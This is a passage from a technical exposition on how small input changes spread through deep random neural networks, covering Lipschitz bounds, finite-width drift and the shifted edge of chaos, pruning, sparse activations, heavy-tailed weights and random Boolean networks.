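Bartlett and colleagues cover all nearby points at once by checking a fine grid of points and showing that the points in between behave similarly. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which would make the argument fail in very wide layers. But a narrow layer limits the number of dimensions for all the layers that follow. If 1,000 neurons feed a layer of 100,000, the changes that can reach the wider layer vary in at most 1,000 independent ways. Bartlett and colleagues therefore start a new grid at each layer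 that is narrower than every layer before it. The narrowest layer so far, which they call the bottleneck, determines both the size of the grid and the bound on how far a perturbation can spread.

The result holds only when depth is limited, because Bartlett and colleagues also proved that when depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function, so no small input change can flip the sign of its output. Compression at the critical point makes the function nearly constant. In the infinite-width theory, two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.996 after 100 ReLU layers, and their outputs have opposite signs in only about 3 per cent of networks.

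Small changes last much longer than this. A 1 per cent change, which is enough when there are 10,000 inputs, takes about 940 layers to lose half its size if its direction is random. If chosen directions behave similarly, adversarial examples should begin to disappear at depths of a few times √d. This estimate is rough, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open how sensitivity declines between the two regimes.

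### The steepest point in the input space

The output may change much faster near other inputs than the gradient at one input indicates. The Lipschitz constant accounts for all inputs because it is the largest possible ratio between the change in the output and the length of the change in the input, over all pairs of inputs. For deep random ReLU networks, *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) gives a lower bound proportional to √d and an upper bound that grows exponentially with depth, which leaves a wide gap between them.

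Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, closed this gap for wide networks without biases. They used hidden weights of variance 2/N and output weights of variance 1, so that the output is typically about as large as the length of the input. The gradient at a fixed input then has a length of order √d, and the Lipschitz constant is of order

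√(d ln(eL))

Here L is the number of hidden layers and e is about 2.72. Apart from constant factors, the steepest point of a network is about 2.4 times as steep as a typical point with 100 layers, and about 2.8 times as steep with 1,000 layers. The proof requires a width N of at least a constant times d L⁶ ln(eL), so it covers only networks that are extremely wide for their depth.

The logarithm comes from the number of places where the gradient can take a substantially different value. Moving the input by a relative distance of 1/L switches roughly 1/L of the neurons in each layer. Over L layers, these switches change the gradient substantially. The input space contains about L^d regions of this size, and the largest of L^d nearly independent Gaussian values is of order √(d ln L).

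An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant also limits how small an adversarial perturbation can be. Unless the output is close to zero, a change much smaller than 1/√(d ln(eL)) of the input's length cannot flip the output's sign. The simple gradient step is therefore within a factor of √ln(eL) of the best possible attack, apart from constants. If an attacker may change every pixel by at most a fixed amount η, the output can change by up to order d√ln(eL) × η. For pixels of size 1, the η needed to flip the sign is again about 1/√d, apart from the logarithm.

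These results are consistent with the singular values above, the largest of which grows as √L, because that growth occurs when the input has as many dimensions as the layers. Dirksen and colleagues showed that if d is below about N/L², the Jacobian from the input to any hidden layer stretches any direction by at most a constant factor. For 100 layers, this condition requires layers about 10,000 times as wide as the input. The input can then reach only a small, randomly placed part of the space that contains the strongly enlarged directions. The factor √d in the Lipschitz constant comes from the output neuron, which adds up the hidden changes with weights that an attacker can exploit.

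The lower bound still holds with any biases, because adding them to a ReLU network cannot reduce its Lipschitz constant. For biases drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution such as a Gaussian, Dirksen and colleagues proved an upper bound of order √d(√L + √ln N). It is unknown whether the Lipschitz constant actually grows this much with depth or the proof overestimates it.

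## Limited width: why the typical change differs from the average

In layers of limited width, the factor by which each layer multiplies a perturbation's squared size varies around χ from layer to layer and from network to network. At χ = 1, the average squared size over many networks stays at or close to its original value, but this variation makes the perturbation shrink in most networks.

### From a product of factors to a random walk

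Suppose again that each layer multiplies the squared size by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The logarithm of the squared size then rises by 0.095 or falls by 0.105 at each layer, so it follows a random walk with an average step, or drift, of −0.005. After 1,000 layers, the mean squared size over many networks is still 1, but the median is 0.007 and the perturbation has shrunk in about 95 per cent of networks.

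The negative drift comes from the curvature of the logarithm. If a layer's factor is 1 + ε, where ε has mean zero and a small variance v, then ln(1 + ε) is about ε − ε²/2, which averages −v/2. In the example, v is 0.01. Over L independent layers, these logarithms add up to a nearly Gaussian total with mean −vL/2 and variance vL, so the squared size is approximately log-normal with median e^(−vL/2). The mean of a log-normal quantity is its median times e raised to half the variance of its logarithm, here e^(vL/2), so the mean stays at 1.

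### ReLU networks and the sum of reciprocal widths

For a wide ReLU layer with σ_w² = 2, the variance v is 5/N because the layer's factor is the average of N contributions, one from each sending neuron, and each contribution has variance 5. A neuron contributes twice the square of its incoming change if it is active, and nothing if it is inactive. When the incoming changes are Gaussian and scaled to have variance 1, this contribution has mean 1 and mean square 4 × ½ × 3 = 6, so its variance is 6 − 1² = 5.

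Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the log-normal description becomes exact when depth and width grow together. For ReLU layers of widths n_1, n_2 and so on, the logarithm of the squared size, relative to its starting value, is nearly Gaussian with mean −β/2 and variance β, where

β = 5 (1/n_1 + 1/n_2 + ⋯ + 1/n_L)

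When the widths all equal N, β is 5L/N, so the ratio of depth to width determines both the typical shrinkage and the spread. Non-Gaussian weights give the same β, apart from a small correction from the first layer, as long as their distribution is symmetric around zero, has finite moments and gives no single value a positive probability.

A network with 100 layers of 100 neurons has β = 5. The mean of the squared size stays at 1, but its median is e^(−2.5), or about 0.08, which corresponds to a size d of about 0.29. About two thirds of these networks have a squared size between 0.009 and 0.77. The next table gives the log-normal results for other ratios of depth to width.

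| Depth divided by width | β | Median squared size | Share of networks in which the perturbation shrinks | Share of networks that supplies half the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 54% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 64% | 24% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.08 | 87% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 50 | 10⁻¹¹ | 99.98% | less than 10⁻¹² |

In the last row, the theoretical mean is exactly 1, but a simulation of a million networks would almost certainly not include the rare networks with changes large enough to raise the average to that value. Its estimate of the mean would therefore be far too low.

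A perturbation therefore keeps its size at any depth if the width goes to infinity first, but shrinks towards zero if the depth goes to infinity while the width stays fixed.

Hanin and Nica obtain the sum of reciprocal widths by counting paths through the network. The mean square of the squared size is a sum over pairs of paths from input to output. In a layer of width n, two random paths pass through the same neuron with probability 1/n, and in a ReLU network each shared neuron multiplies the pair's contribution by 6. Each layer therefore contributes a factor of about 1 + 5/n, and the product over all layers is about e^β.

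Narrow layers contribute most to this sum. If half of the 100 layers have 50 neurons and the other half have 150, the total number of neurons is unchanged, but β rises from 5 to 6.7 and the median squared size falls from 0.08 to 0.04. Hanin (2018) points out in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* that equal widths give the smallest sum for a fixed depth and total number of neurons.

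Hanin showed that in a ReLU network with the standard weight variance, the mean square of each entry of the Jacobian is exactly one over the number of inputs, whatever the depth and the widths of the hidden layers. The mean fourth power grows exponentially with the sum of the reciprocal widths. For Gaussian weights, Hanin's bounds put the coefficient of this sum in the exponent between ½ and 18, which includes Hanin and Nica's value of 5 for the whole perturbation. The same sum controls how much the squared derivatives vary within a single network. As layers are added, this variation stays bounded only if the infinite sum of reciprocal widths is finite. The sum is finite if the widths grow as the square of the layer number, but not if they grow only linearly.

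### Lyapunov exponents at a fixed width

Hanin and Nica's approximation requires wide layers. For leaky ReLU networks without biases, *Optimal Initialization in Depth* holds the width fixed at any value, even a very small one, and lets the depth grow. It proves two limit theorems for |X_L|, the length of the signal after L layers. The first is a law of large numbers, under which (1/L) ln |X_L| approaches a fixed number λ, the Lyapunov exponent, in almost every random network. The second is a central limit theorem, under which the deviation of ln |X_L| from λL is approximately Gaussian, with a standard deviation proportional to √L.

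The theorems are about the signal, but a small change to it follows the same random walk. A leaky ReLU neuron's slope depends only on the sign of its pre-activation, and both signs are equally likely, so a layer's random factor has the same distribution for the change as for the signal.

For Gaussian weights, the exponent has an explicit formula. With width N and slope α for negative pre-activations, it is

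λ = ln(σ_w/√N) + I(N, α)

I(N, α) = ∫₀^∞ (1/(2t)) [e^(−t) − (½(1+2t)^(−1/2) + ½(1+2α²t)^(−1/2))^N] dt

The integral is the average logarithm of the length of a layer's output when the pre-activations have variance 1. Writing the logarithm of a sum over neurons in this form lets every neuron contribute an identical factor, which is why the factor is raised to the power N. Each factor is an average over the two equally likely slopes, 1 and α.

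In wide layers the formula simplifies to

λ ≈ ½ ln(σ_w²(1+α²)/2) − C_α/(4N), with C_α = (5 − 2α² + 5α⁴)/(1+α²)²

The first term is zero at the usual weight variance, 2/(1+α²), and the second is always negative. As α approaches 0, C_α approaches 5. λ describes length, so it is half the drift of the squared size. Doubling the second term therefore gives −5/(2N) per layer for ReLU, which equals Hanin and Nica's −β/2 divided by the number of layers.

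The table gives values for α = 0.1, where the usual weight variance is 1.98. The exponents come from the paper, and the third and last columns follow from its formula.

| Width | λ, Gaussian weights | Typical length after 100 layers | λ, orthogonal weights | Gaussian σ_w² that makes λ zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.188 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.123 | 2.88 |
| 64 | −0.020 | 0.14 | −0.012 | 2.06 |
| 1,024 | −0.001 | 0.89 | −0.001 | 1.985 |

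At the usual variance, a 100-layer network of width 8 loses almost every signal, even though the mean squared length stays exactly constant. At width 1,024, the typical length shrinks by about a tenth.

Choosing the weight variance in the last column removes the drift, but ln |X_L| still varies by an amount proportional to √L. To reduce this variation, *Optimal Initialization in Depth* proposes drawing about √L sets of weights before training and keeping the set whose average output length is closest to 1.

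The law of large numbers fails for pure ReLU at any fixed width. In each layer, all N neurons are inactive at once with probability 2^(−N), and without biases the signal is then zero in every later layer. This happens about once in 256 layers with 8 neurons, but is too rare to matter in practice with 100. The paper also finds by simulation that the central limit theorem fails for tanh, where saturation limits the strength of the signal. The difference between two nearly equal tanh signals is too small for saturation to limit it in the same way, so its logarithm can still follow a random walk.

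### The drift in tanh networks, term by term

For smooth activation functions, the slopes depend on the signal strength, which itself fluctuates in a layer of limited width. Caesar calculated the resulting drift to first order in 1/N. The calculation starts from the step that the logarithm of the squared size takes in one layer:

step = ln σ_w² + ln[(1/N) Σ_j φ′(z_j)² η_j²]

Here η_j is the change at neuron j, scaled to variance 1. In an infinitely wide layer, the average in the brackets equals the mean squared slope P, and the step is ln χ. In a layer of N neurons, the average step is

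drift = ln χ + a₁/N

and a₁ has four parts:

a₁ = −½(3P₄/P² − 1) + 2q*(P′/P) N E[r²] + (P′/P) N E[x] + ½(P″/P − P′²/P²) N E[x²]

P₄ is the mean fourth power of the slope, and P′ and P″ are the first and second derivatives of P with respect to signal strength. The variable x is the deviation of the signal strength from its steady value q*, and r is the correlation between the perturbation and the signal. Both x and r are typically of order 1/√N, so Nx² and Nr² do not depend on width. The table gives the four parts for the tanh network at the edge of chaos with σ_w² = 1.761 and σ_b² = 0.05.

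| Part | Cause | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First | The logarithm of a fluctuating average is lower, on average, than the logarithm of its mean | −1.51 |
| Second | Chance alignment with the signal puts the largest changes on the flattest neurons | −0.40 |
| Third | The mean signal is slightly weaker than q*, so the slopes are steeper | +0.13 |
| Fourth | ln P curves upwards, so a varying signal raises its average | +0.10 |
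| Sum a₁ | | −1.68 |

The first part follows from the same argument as for ReLU. A neuron's contribution φ′² η² has mean P and mean square 3P₄, because the mean fourth power of a Gaussian variable with variance 1 is 3. The relative variance of the average over N neurons is therefore (3P₄/P² − 1)/N, and minus half of this enters the drift. Since P₄ is at least P², the coefficient of 1/N in this part is at most −1 for any activation function. It is −1 for linear neurons and −2.5 for ReLU. The other three parts are zero for both types of neuron, because the mean squared slope of their activation functions does not depend on signal strength.

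The remaining parts depend on the size of the fluctuations. Each layer passes on about 52 per cent of the signal's deviation from q* and adds a new random deviation with variance 0.22/N. After many layers, the variance of the total deviation settles at 0.22/[(1 − 0.52²)N], or about 0.30/N. The correlation r behaves in the same way, with a variance of about 0.60/N. Because r enters as a square, the alignment reduces the perturbation whether r is positive or negative.

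The variance of the walk also grows by a fixed b₁/N per layer, with b₁ = 3.99 in this network. About three quarters of this growth comes from the average over neurons. Most of the rest arises because a weak signal tends to stay weak for a few layers, which keeps the slopes steeper than usual across those layers.

To test the formula, Caesar used a simulation that needs no weight matrices. With Gaussian weights, the pre-activations of the two inputs at any neuron of the next layer are a pair of Gaussian variables, independent of the pairs at other neurons. Their variances and covariance are averages over the current layer. The simulation computes these averages, draws N new pairs and repeats, which reproduces the random network exactly at any width. Along the edge of chaos, for q* between 0.02 and 1, the measured drift agreed with a₁/N to within about 1 per cent at width 256 and 2 per cent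 at width 64.

### Where the edge of chaos lies at a given width

A typical perturbation keeps its size when the drift is zero, so ln χ must equal −a₁/N. Since a₁ is negative, χ must be slightly greater than 1. Caesar calls the variances that satisfy this condition the finite-width edge of chaos.

For tanh, the weight variance must change by more than χ does, because larger weights also strengthen the signal, which flattens the slopes. At σ_b² = 0.05, raising σ_w² by 0.01 raises ln χ by only 0.0021, a slope of about 0.213. Raising ln χ by the required 1.68/N therefore means raising σ_w² by about 7.9/N. ReLU does not saturate, so larger weights do not flatten its slopes, and the critical variance moves from 2 to about 2 + 5/N.

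| Width | Critical σ_w² for tanh, σ_b² = 0.05 | Critical σ_w² for ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1.761 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.769 | 2.005 |
| 256 | 1.792 | 2.020 |
| 64 | 1.884 | 2.080 |

Caesar located the tanh edge in simulations by finding the weight variance at which the measured drift changes sign. The result matched the formula within the statistical error at widths of 256 and above. At width 64, the measured shift was 0.14 instead of the predicted 0.12. The next term of the expansion, of order 1/N², would explain this difference.

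The effect of this small shift builds up over depth. In a tanh network of width 64 at the infinite-width edge, the typical squared size of a change falls by a factor of about 14 in 100 layers. Backward gradients follow the same walk, so their squared size typically falls by the same factor.

Orthogonal weights reduce the shift because only the activation function then makes the layer's factor fluctuate. In the tanh network above, a₁ is −0.51 instead of −1.68, and its first part shrinks from −1.51 to −0.40. The benefit is smaller for ReLU, where a₁ changes only from −2.5 to −1.5, because the random pattern of inactive neurons remains. In simulations of tanh networks, the shift was about four times smaller with orthogonal weights than with Gaussian weights. This supports the explanation, although the measured drift for orthogonal weights was 13 to 18 per cent weaker than Caesar's theory predicts,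 and Caesar could not find the cause.

The 1/N formula breaks down near the start of the tanh edge, where σ_w² is 1 and there are no biases. With zero biases, ln χ is approximately (σ_w² − 1)²/3, so increasing σ_w² slightly above 1 barely changes χ. Offsetting a drift of order 1/N therefore requires a shift in σ_w² of order 1/√N. Solving the condition without the linear approximation gives a critical σ_w² of 1.31 at width 64 and 1.13 at width 256, instead of 1.

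The expansion also assumes that the signal settles within far fewer than N layers. For tanh, this requires q* to be much larger than 1/(2N). A network with width 16 and q* = 0.02 does not meet this condition, and the formula gives a₁ = −1.02, while the simulations gave −0.64.

### What remains random when the drift is zero

Even on the finite-width edge, a particular network does not preserve a perturbation's size exactly. The logarithm of the squared size has a standard deviation of √(b₁L/N), which is 2 for tanh when depth equals width. One standard deviation is therefore a factor of about 2.7 in the size d, up or down. The probability that the size stays above its starting value for n layers in a row falls only as 1/√n, so long stretches above that value are common.

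The next table shows how often a small perturbation ends within a factor of ten of its original size d in tanh networks with σ_b² = 0.05. It treats the logarithm as Gaussian and uses a₁ = −1.68 and b₁ = 3.99 throughout.

| Depth divided by width | Infinite-width edge | Finite-width edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 93% | 98% |
| 3 | 45% | 82% |
| 10 | 3% | 53% |

Correcting the weight variance therefore makes little difference in networks much wider than they are deep. It helps considerably when depth is several times the width, but when depth is 10 times the width, about half the networks still miss the target. Only greater width or weights that fluctuate less can reduce this remaining spread.

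The outcome also depends on the inputs, so a network that strongly shrinks one small change may preserve or enlarge another. Caesar sent 200 pairs of nearly equal inputs through each of 1,000 tanh networks with 200 layers of 64 neurons, at the infinite-width edge. The distance shrank for 93 per cent of all pairs, and the average logarithm of the squared size was −5.29, close to the predicted −5.24. Differences between networks accounted for about two fifths of the variance, and differences between pairs in the same network accounted for the rest.

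### How much information about similarity survives

The random walk also limits how accurately the outputs reflect the original similarity of two inputs. After L layers, it has added noise with a variance proportional to L/N to the logarithm of their decorrelation. In Caesar's measurements, the information that survived in tanh networks with weak signals, where compression is negligible, closely followed

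I = ½ log₂(1 + 1.2 N/L)

bits per pair. The form is that of a standard formula for a channel with Gaussian noise, and 1.2 is a fitted constant. The table compares networks that have the same ratio of width to depth but different sizes.

| Width divided by depth | Smaller network | Larger network | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.81 bits (40 layers of 64) | 0.82 bits (160 layers of 256) | 0.77 |
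| 3.2 | 1.14 bits (40 layers of 128) | 1.15 bits (160 layers of 512) | 1.14 |
| 6.4 | 1.50 bits (10 layers of 64) | 1.56 bits (40 layers of 256) | 1.56 |
| 12.8 | 1.96 bits (10 layers of 128) | 2.01 bits (40 layers of 512) | 2.02 |

A network with four times the depth needs about four times the width to transmit the same amount of information. At a fixed depth, doubling the width adds at most half a bit. Transmitting one bit per pair requires a width about 2.5 times the depth, and transmitting two bits requires about 12.5 times.

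ReLU networks do not follow this law, because their compression increases with depth at any width. At a ratio of 1.6, they transmitted 0.36 bits through 40 layers but only 0.18 through 160.

### Does limited width move the edge of chaos?

Before Caesar's calculation, theory and simulation appeared to disagree about the shift. In *The edge of chaos*, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021) used statistical field theory to study whether limited width moves the critical point of random networks. They calculated corrections in powers of depth divided by width. These corrections changed the depth scale over which correlations persist, but did not appear to move the critical point. They advised scepticism about this conclusion because their expansion holds only for small enough weight variances and breaks down at the critical point. Caesar cites a 2026 calculation by Terin that also found no shift at the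 order considered, but left open a shift at higher orders.

Simulations suggested otherwise. In *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Tamai and colleagues compare the edge of chaos to an absorbing phase transition. In physics, such transitions occur in systems that can enter a certain state but never leave it, such as the state in which an epidemic has died out. In a network without noise, two identical signals form such a state. For infinitely wide networks, the paper shows that the approach to this state follows the scaling laws of the mean-field theory of such transitions, and that different activation functions give the same curve after the first few layers. Caesar reports that, for limited width, Tamai and colleagues fitted an additional decay of the mean decorrelation at a rate proportional to 1/N, but left the calculation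 of this rate open. Caesar also reports that simulations by this group and two others place the transition at a larger weight variance, with a shift that shrinks as width grows. Maps of the boundary by D'Inverno and colleagues (2026), each drawn for one fixed set of random numbers, also show effects of limited width.

Caesar's explanation is that the two sides measured different quantities. The calculations averaged over networks, while the simulations followed individual networks, which show the typical value. The weight variances at which these two quantities stay constant are different:

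| Activation function | Mean squared size constant | Typical squared size constant |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no biases | exactly 2 at any width | about 2 + 5/N |
| Tanh, σ_b² = 0.05 | slightly below 1.761, by an amount of order 1/N | about 1.761 + 7.9/N |

For tanh at the infinite-width edge, the log-normal formula implies that the mean squared size grows at a rate of (a₁ + ½b₁)/N, or about 0.32/N, per layer. This estimate is rough because rare networks dominate the mean. Caesar's simulations along the edge gave rates between 0.1/N and 0.8/N at widths of 64 and 256, so the mean grows while the typical value shrinks.

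An expansion in powers of L/N can also hide a shift. If limited width changes the drift by c/N, the squared size after L layers changes by a factor of e^(cL/N), which is about 1 + cL/N when the network is much wider than deep. In a tanh network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, this correction is less than 2 per cent, so it looks like a small adjustment to the result at a given weight variance. The higher terms combine into visible exponential growth or decay only when the depth is comparable to the width, and a calculation that stops after the first term cannot show this.

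The additional decay that Tamai and colleagues fitted needs a separate explanation because it is a decay in the mean. It applies to inputs that differ by more than a very small amount, for which compression matters. Compression depends on the square of the decorrelation, and random variation between networks raises the average of this square. The mean decorrelation therefore falls faster than in an infinitely wide network, and the typical value falls faster still.

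The shift is well established for ReLU and leaky ReLU, because *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, Caesar, and Hanin and Nica obtain the same 1/N term by different methods. For tanh, the evidence for the value of 7.9/N is Caesar's expansion and simulations from the same work.

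## Sparse connections and on/off neurons

In all the networks described so far, every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Many networks have far fewer connections, because engineers remove weights to save memory and computing time or because the network models a sparse system, such as the genes of a cell. For neurons with a graded output, such as ReLU and tanh, having fewer connections has little effect on how small changes travel if the remaining weights are large enough to compensate. For on/off neurons, the number of connections helps determine whether a small change dies out or spreads.

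### Removing weights at random

Pruning removes weights from a network. Suppose each weight is removed independently with probability s, the sparsity. A neuron's squared sensitivity is a sum with one term for each incoming connection, and on average only a fraction 1 − s of these terms remains. In a ReLU network, the growth factor therefore falls from χ to (1 − s)χ, and each layer multiplies the length of a small change by an extra factor of √(1 − s). If a network at its critical point loses 90 per cent of its weights, this factor is 0.316, and only 1/100,000 of the length is left after 10 layers. Multiplying the remaining weights by 1/√(1 − s), here 3.16, restores the original variance and brings χ back to 1.

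In tanh networks, χ falls less than proportionally when weights are removed, because weaker weights also weaken the signal and leave the neurons on steeper parts of their curve. With σ_b² = 0.05, for example, removing two thirds of the weights lowers σ_w² from 3 to 1. Once the signal has settled again, χ has fallen from 1.21 to 0.76, whereas a proportional fall would have taken it to 0.40. Pruning can also bring a chaotic tanh network to the edge of chaos, which happens here once 41 per cent of the weights are removed.

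Rescaling also preserves the largest response to a small change. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* proves that, in ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, the largest singular value of the pruned and rescaled Jacobian approaches that of the unpruned one as the width N grows. The proof requires the share of remaining weights, 1 − s, to be much larger than (ln N)⁹/N. If too few weights remain, rescaling makes them so large that single connections can dominate the response.

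This condition gives no guidance for a real network, because (ln N)⁹ is larger than N at every practical width and stays larger until N reaches about 25 trillion. The paper describes the condition as sufficient but probably stricter than necessary. In its simulations with 256 neurons per layer, rescaling stopped working at a sparsity of about 99 per cent.

At that sparsity, a neuron has only 2.6 incoming connections on average. About half of them come from inactive ReLU neurons, so more than a quarter of the neurons in the next layer receive no input at all. Without biases, these neurons output zero, so some neurons in later layers lose input too. In a very wide network with so few connections, the share of active neurons would fall from 50 to about 20 per cent. With fewer than two connections per neuron, all activity would eventually die out. Rescaling still keeps the mean squared size of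 a perturbation constant, but a few neurons with very large changes account for more and more of it. With Gaussian weights, this concentration grows from layer to layer once neurons have fewer than six connections on average.

Rescaling the remaining weights after pruning preserves a random network's sensitivity to small input changes, but not its output. Li and Saad (2019), in *Large Deviation Analysis of Function Sensitivity in Random Deep Neural Networks*, compared random networks with pruned and rescaled copies that received the same input. After one layer, the correlation between the two sets of pre-activations is √(1 − s), where s is the fraction of weights removed. With 90 per cent of the weights removed, the correlation is only 0.32.

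### Removing the smallest weights

Engineers often remove the weights with the smallest magnitudes. These weights contribute little to a neuron's sensitivity, so the remaining weights need a smaller correction. The table gives the values for Gaussian weights.

| Weights removed | Variance left, random pruning | Variance left, smallest removed | Rescaling factor, random pruning | Rescaling factor, smallest removed |
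|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 93% | 1.41 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 10% | 44% | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| 99% | 1% | 8.5% | 10 | 3.44 |

If the smallest 90 per cent of weights are removed, rescaling the rest by the factor for random pruning would multiply the length of a small change by 2.1 in every layer, or by about 1,600 over 10 layers. In simulations, *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* found that the Jacobian was unstable both without rescaling and with the factor for random pruning, but stable with a separate factor for magnitude pruning.

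The paper's formula for this factor, where t is the magnitude below which weights disappear, is

√( √(π/(N t²)) × e^(N t²/4) )

The approximation is accurate only when almost all weights have been removed. With 90 per cent removed, it gives 1.72 instead of 1.51, an error that would enlarge a change 3.6-fold over 10 layers. Calculating the remaining variance exactly, as the proof does at the start, avoids this error.

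### How a change in one neuron spreads

Sparse connections slow the spread of a change that starts in a single neuron. If each neuron has K outgoing connections, the change reaches K neurons in the next layer and up to K² in the one after that, and so on until it reaches every neuron in a layer. For example, suppose one neuron changes by 1 in a network of linear neurons with 10,000 per layer, where each neuron has 10 incoming connections from randomly chosen neurons and the weights have variance 1/10.

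| Layers after the change | Neurons reached | Typical change at each | Size d over the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 950 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 6,100 | 0.013 | 0.01 |
| 5 | nearly all | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In a fully connected network, the same change would reach all 10,000 neurons in one step and alter each by about 0.01. The size d is therefore the same on average whether many neurons change slightly or a few change a lot. But d is less predictable in the sparse network at first, because it depends on only a handful of weights. In the first layer, the squared size typically deviates from its average by 55 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent in the fully connected network.

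In a sparse ReLU network, a change can also disappear completely. Each neuron it reaches is inactive with probability 1/2 and then passes nothing on, so a change in one active neuron reaches K/2 active neurons in the next layer on average. With K = 3, about 42 per cent of such changes eventually die out, but the mean squared size over all changes, including those that die out, stays constant.

### Sparse activations

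A network can also save computation by having few active neurons. Even if all the weights are present, most are then multiplied by zero for any given input. Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations*, studied two activation functions that make many neurons output zero. One is a ReLU shifted to the right, which outputs z − τ if the pre-activation z is above a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The other, soft thresholding, also outputs z + τ if z is below −τ, so it gives 0 only between −τ and τ.

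Both functions have slope 1 where they are active and 0 elsewhere. If s now stands for the share of inactive neurons, the mean squared slope is 1 − s, and χ equals 1 when

σ_w² = 1/(1 − s)

For s = 1/2 this is the familiar value of 2 for ReLU. For 85 per cent inactive neurons it is 6.7.

Small changes then keep their size only as long as the signal keeps its strength, and the signal is unstable. A slightly stronger signal pushes more neurons over the threshold, which strengthens the signal in the next layer. Price and colleagues showed that for both functions, the slope of the variance map at its fixed point equals χ. The slope is therefore 1 at the edge of chaos, where χ = 1. Because the map curves upwards, signals below the fixed point return to it but signals above it move away. With a shifted ReLU, 85 per cent inactive neurons and a steady strength of 1, a signal of strength 1.1 grows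 to about 2 after 26 layers, and its growth then accelerates towards a factor of 3.3 per layer. In a layer of limited width, random variation alone can start this growth.

To stabilise the signal, Price and colleagues cap each neuron's output at a maximum m. Strong signals then saturate some neurons, as in a tanh network, so the slope of the variance map falls below 1 while χ can still equal 1. A lower cap stabilises the signal more but narrows the neurons' range of outputs. Some combinations of m and s also create extra fixed points, so a signal that starts too strong may settle at the wrong strength.

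The cap does not give the network dynamical isometry. An activation function whose slope is always 0 or 1 adds s/(1 − s) per layer to the relative variance of the squared singular values, where s is the share of neurons with slope 0. This amount is 1 for ReLU and 5.7 when s is 85 per cent. A random change keeps its average size, but how much a particular change grows or shrinks depends on its direction even more than in an ordinary ReLU network.

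### When a few connections dominate

A fully connected network can behave like a sparse one if a few of its weights are much larger than the rest. This happens when the weights have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are far more common than in a Gaussian. In *Extended critical regimes of deep neural networks*, Qu, Wardak and Gong (2022) analysed networks whose weights follow a Lévy stable distribution. The tail index α of this distribution is 2 for a Gaussian, and smaller values give heavier tails. When α is below 2, the variance is infinite, so χ has no finite value and the theory of the previous sections does not apply.

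With Gaussian weights, thousands of connections each contribute a little to a neuron's squared sensitivity. If the weights are heavy-tailed with α = 1.2, the squared sensitivity is roughly as concentrated as if two or three equal connections supplied all of it, however wide the layer is.

Qu and colleagues therefore used the eigenvalues of each layer's Jacobian, the factors by which the matrix stretches directions that it maps onto themselves. For tanh networks with heavy-tailed weights, they found a broad critical region, rather than a single line, between the phase in which signals die out and the chaotic phase. Fewer eigenvalues are close to zero in this region than at the boundary of the ordered phase, which should let changes in some directions cross more layers. This result is weaker than a line on which χ equals 1, because the eigenvalue criterion does not require the typical size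 of a perturbation to stay constant, and they did not account for how the eigenvectors of successive layers are related.

Heavy tails are common in trained networks. Qu and colleagues fitted stable distributions to 699 weight matrices from 10 pretrained networks and found a tail index below 1.95 in more than 99 per cent of them. In a small network they trained on handwritten digits, the weights started out Gaussian and became heavy-tailed only after about 200 passes through the data. Ordinary networks therefore acquire heavy-tailed weights during training, when the weights no longer meet the theory's assumption that they are independent.

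### Counting flips

On/off neurons need a different measure, because their slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Much of the theory comes from random Boolean networks, which Stuart Kauffman proposed in 1969 as a model of how genes switch one another on and off (Gershenson, *Introduction to Random Boolean Networks*). Each neuron has two states and receives input from K randomly chosen neurons. A rule table lists its next state for each of the 2^K possible input patterns.

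In Kauffman's model, the same neurons update repeatedly with fixed wiring and rules. Derrida and Pomeau simplified the analysis in 1986 by choosing new random wiring and rules at every step. This only approximates Kauffman's model, but it describes a layered network exactly, because each layer has its own random connections.

With on/off neurons, a perturbation is a set of flipped neurons, and d² is proportional to the share of neurons that flip. To find how this share grows, we count, for each input pattern, how many of a neuron's K inputs would change its output if flipped one at a time. The average sensitivity is the mean of this count over all patterns and, unlike the gradient-based sensitivity, doesn't require a slope.

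The average sensitivity, I, is also the expected number of neurons that flip in the next layer when one neuron flips, because that neuron feeds K others on average and each of them flips with probability I/K. I is therefore a branching number, and it replaces χ as the growth factor. Flips die out if I is below 1 and multiply if I is above 1.

For random rules, suppose each entry of the table is "on" with probability p, independently of the others. Flipping one input makes the neuron read a different entry. The two entries differ if the first is on and the second off, or the reverse, which has probability 2p(1 − p). With K inputs, the average sensitivity is therefore 2Kp(1 − p), and the critical point satisfies

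2Kp(1 − p) = 1

Unbiased rules have p = 1/2, so the critical in-degree K is 2. If 90 per cent of the entries are on, flipping an input usually leaves the output unchanged, and the critical in-degree rises to 5.6.

For K = 2, one can check the result by listing all 16 possible rules.

| Type of rule | Number of rules | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 2 | 0 |
| Copies or inverts one input | 4 | 1 |
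| AND, OR and their variants | 8 | 1 |
| On if the inputs differ (XOR), or if they agree | 2 | 2 |

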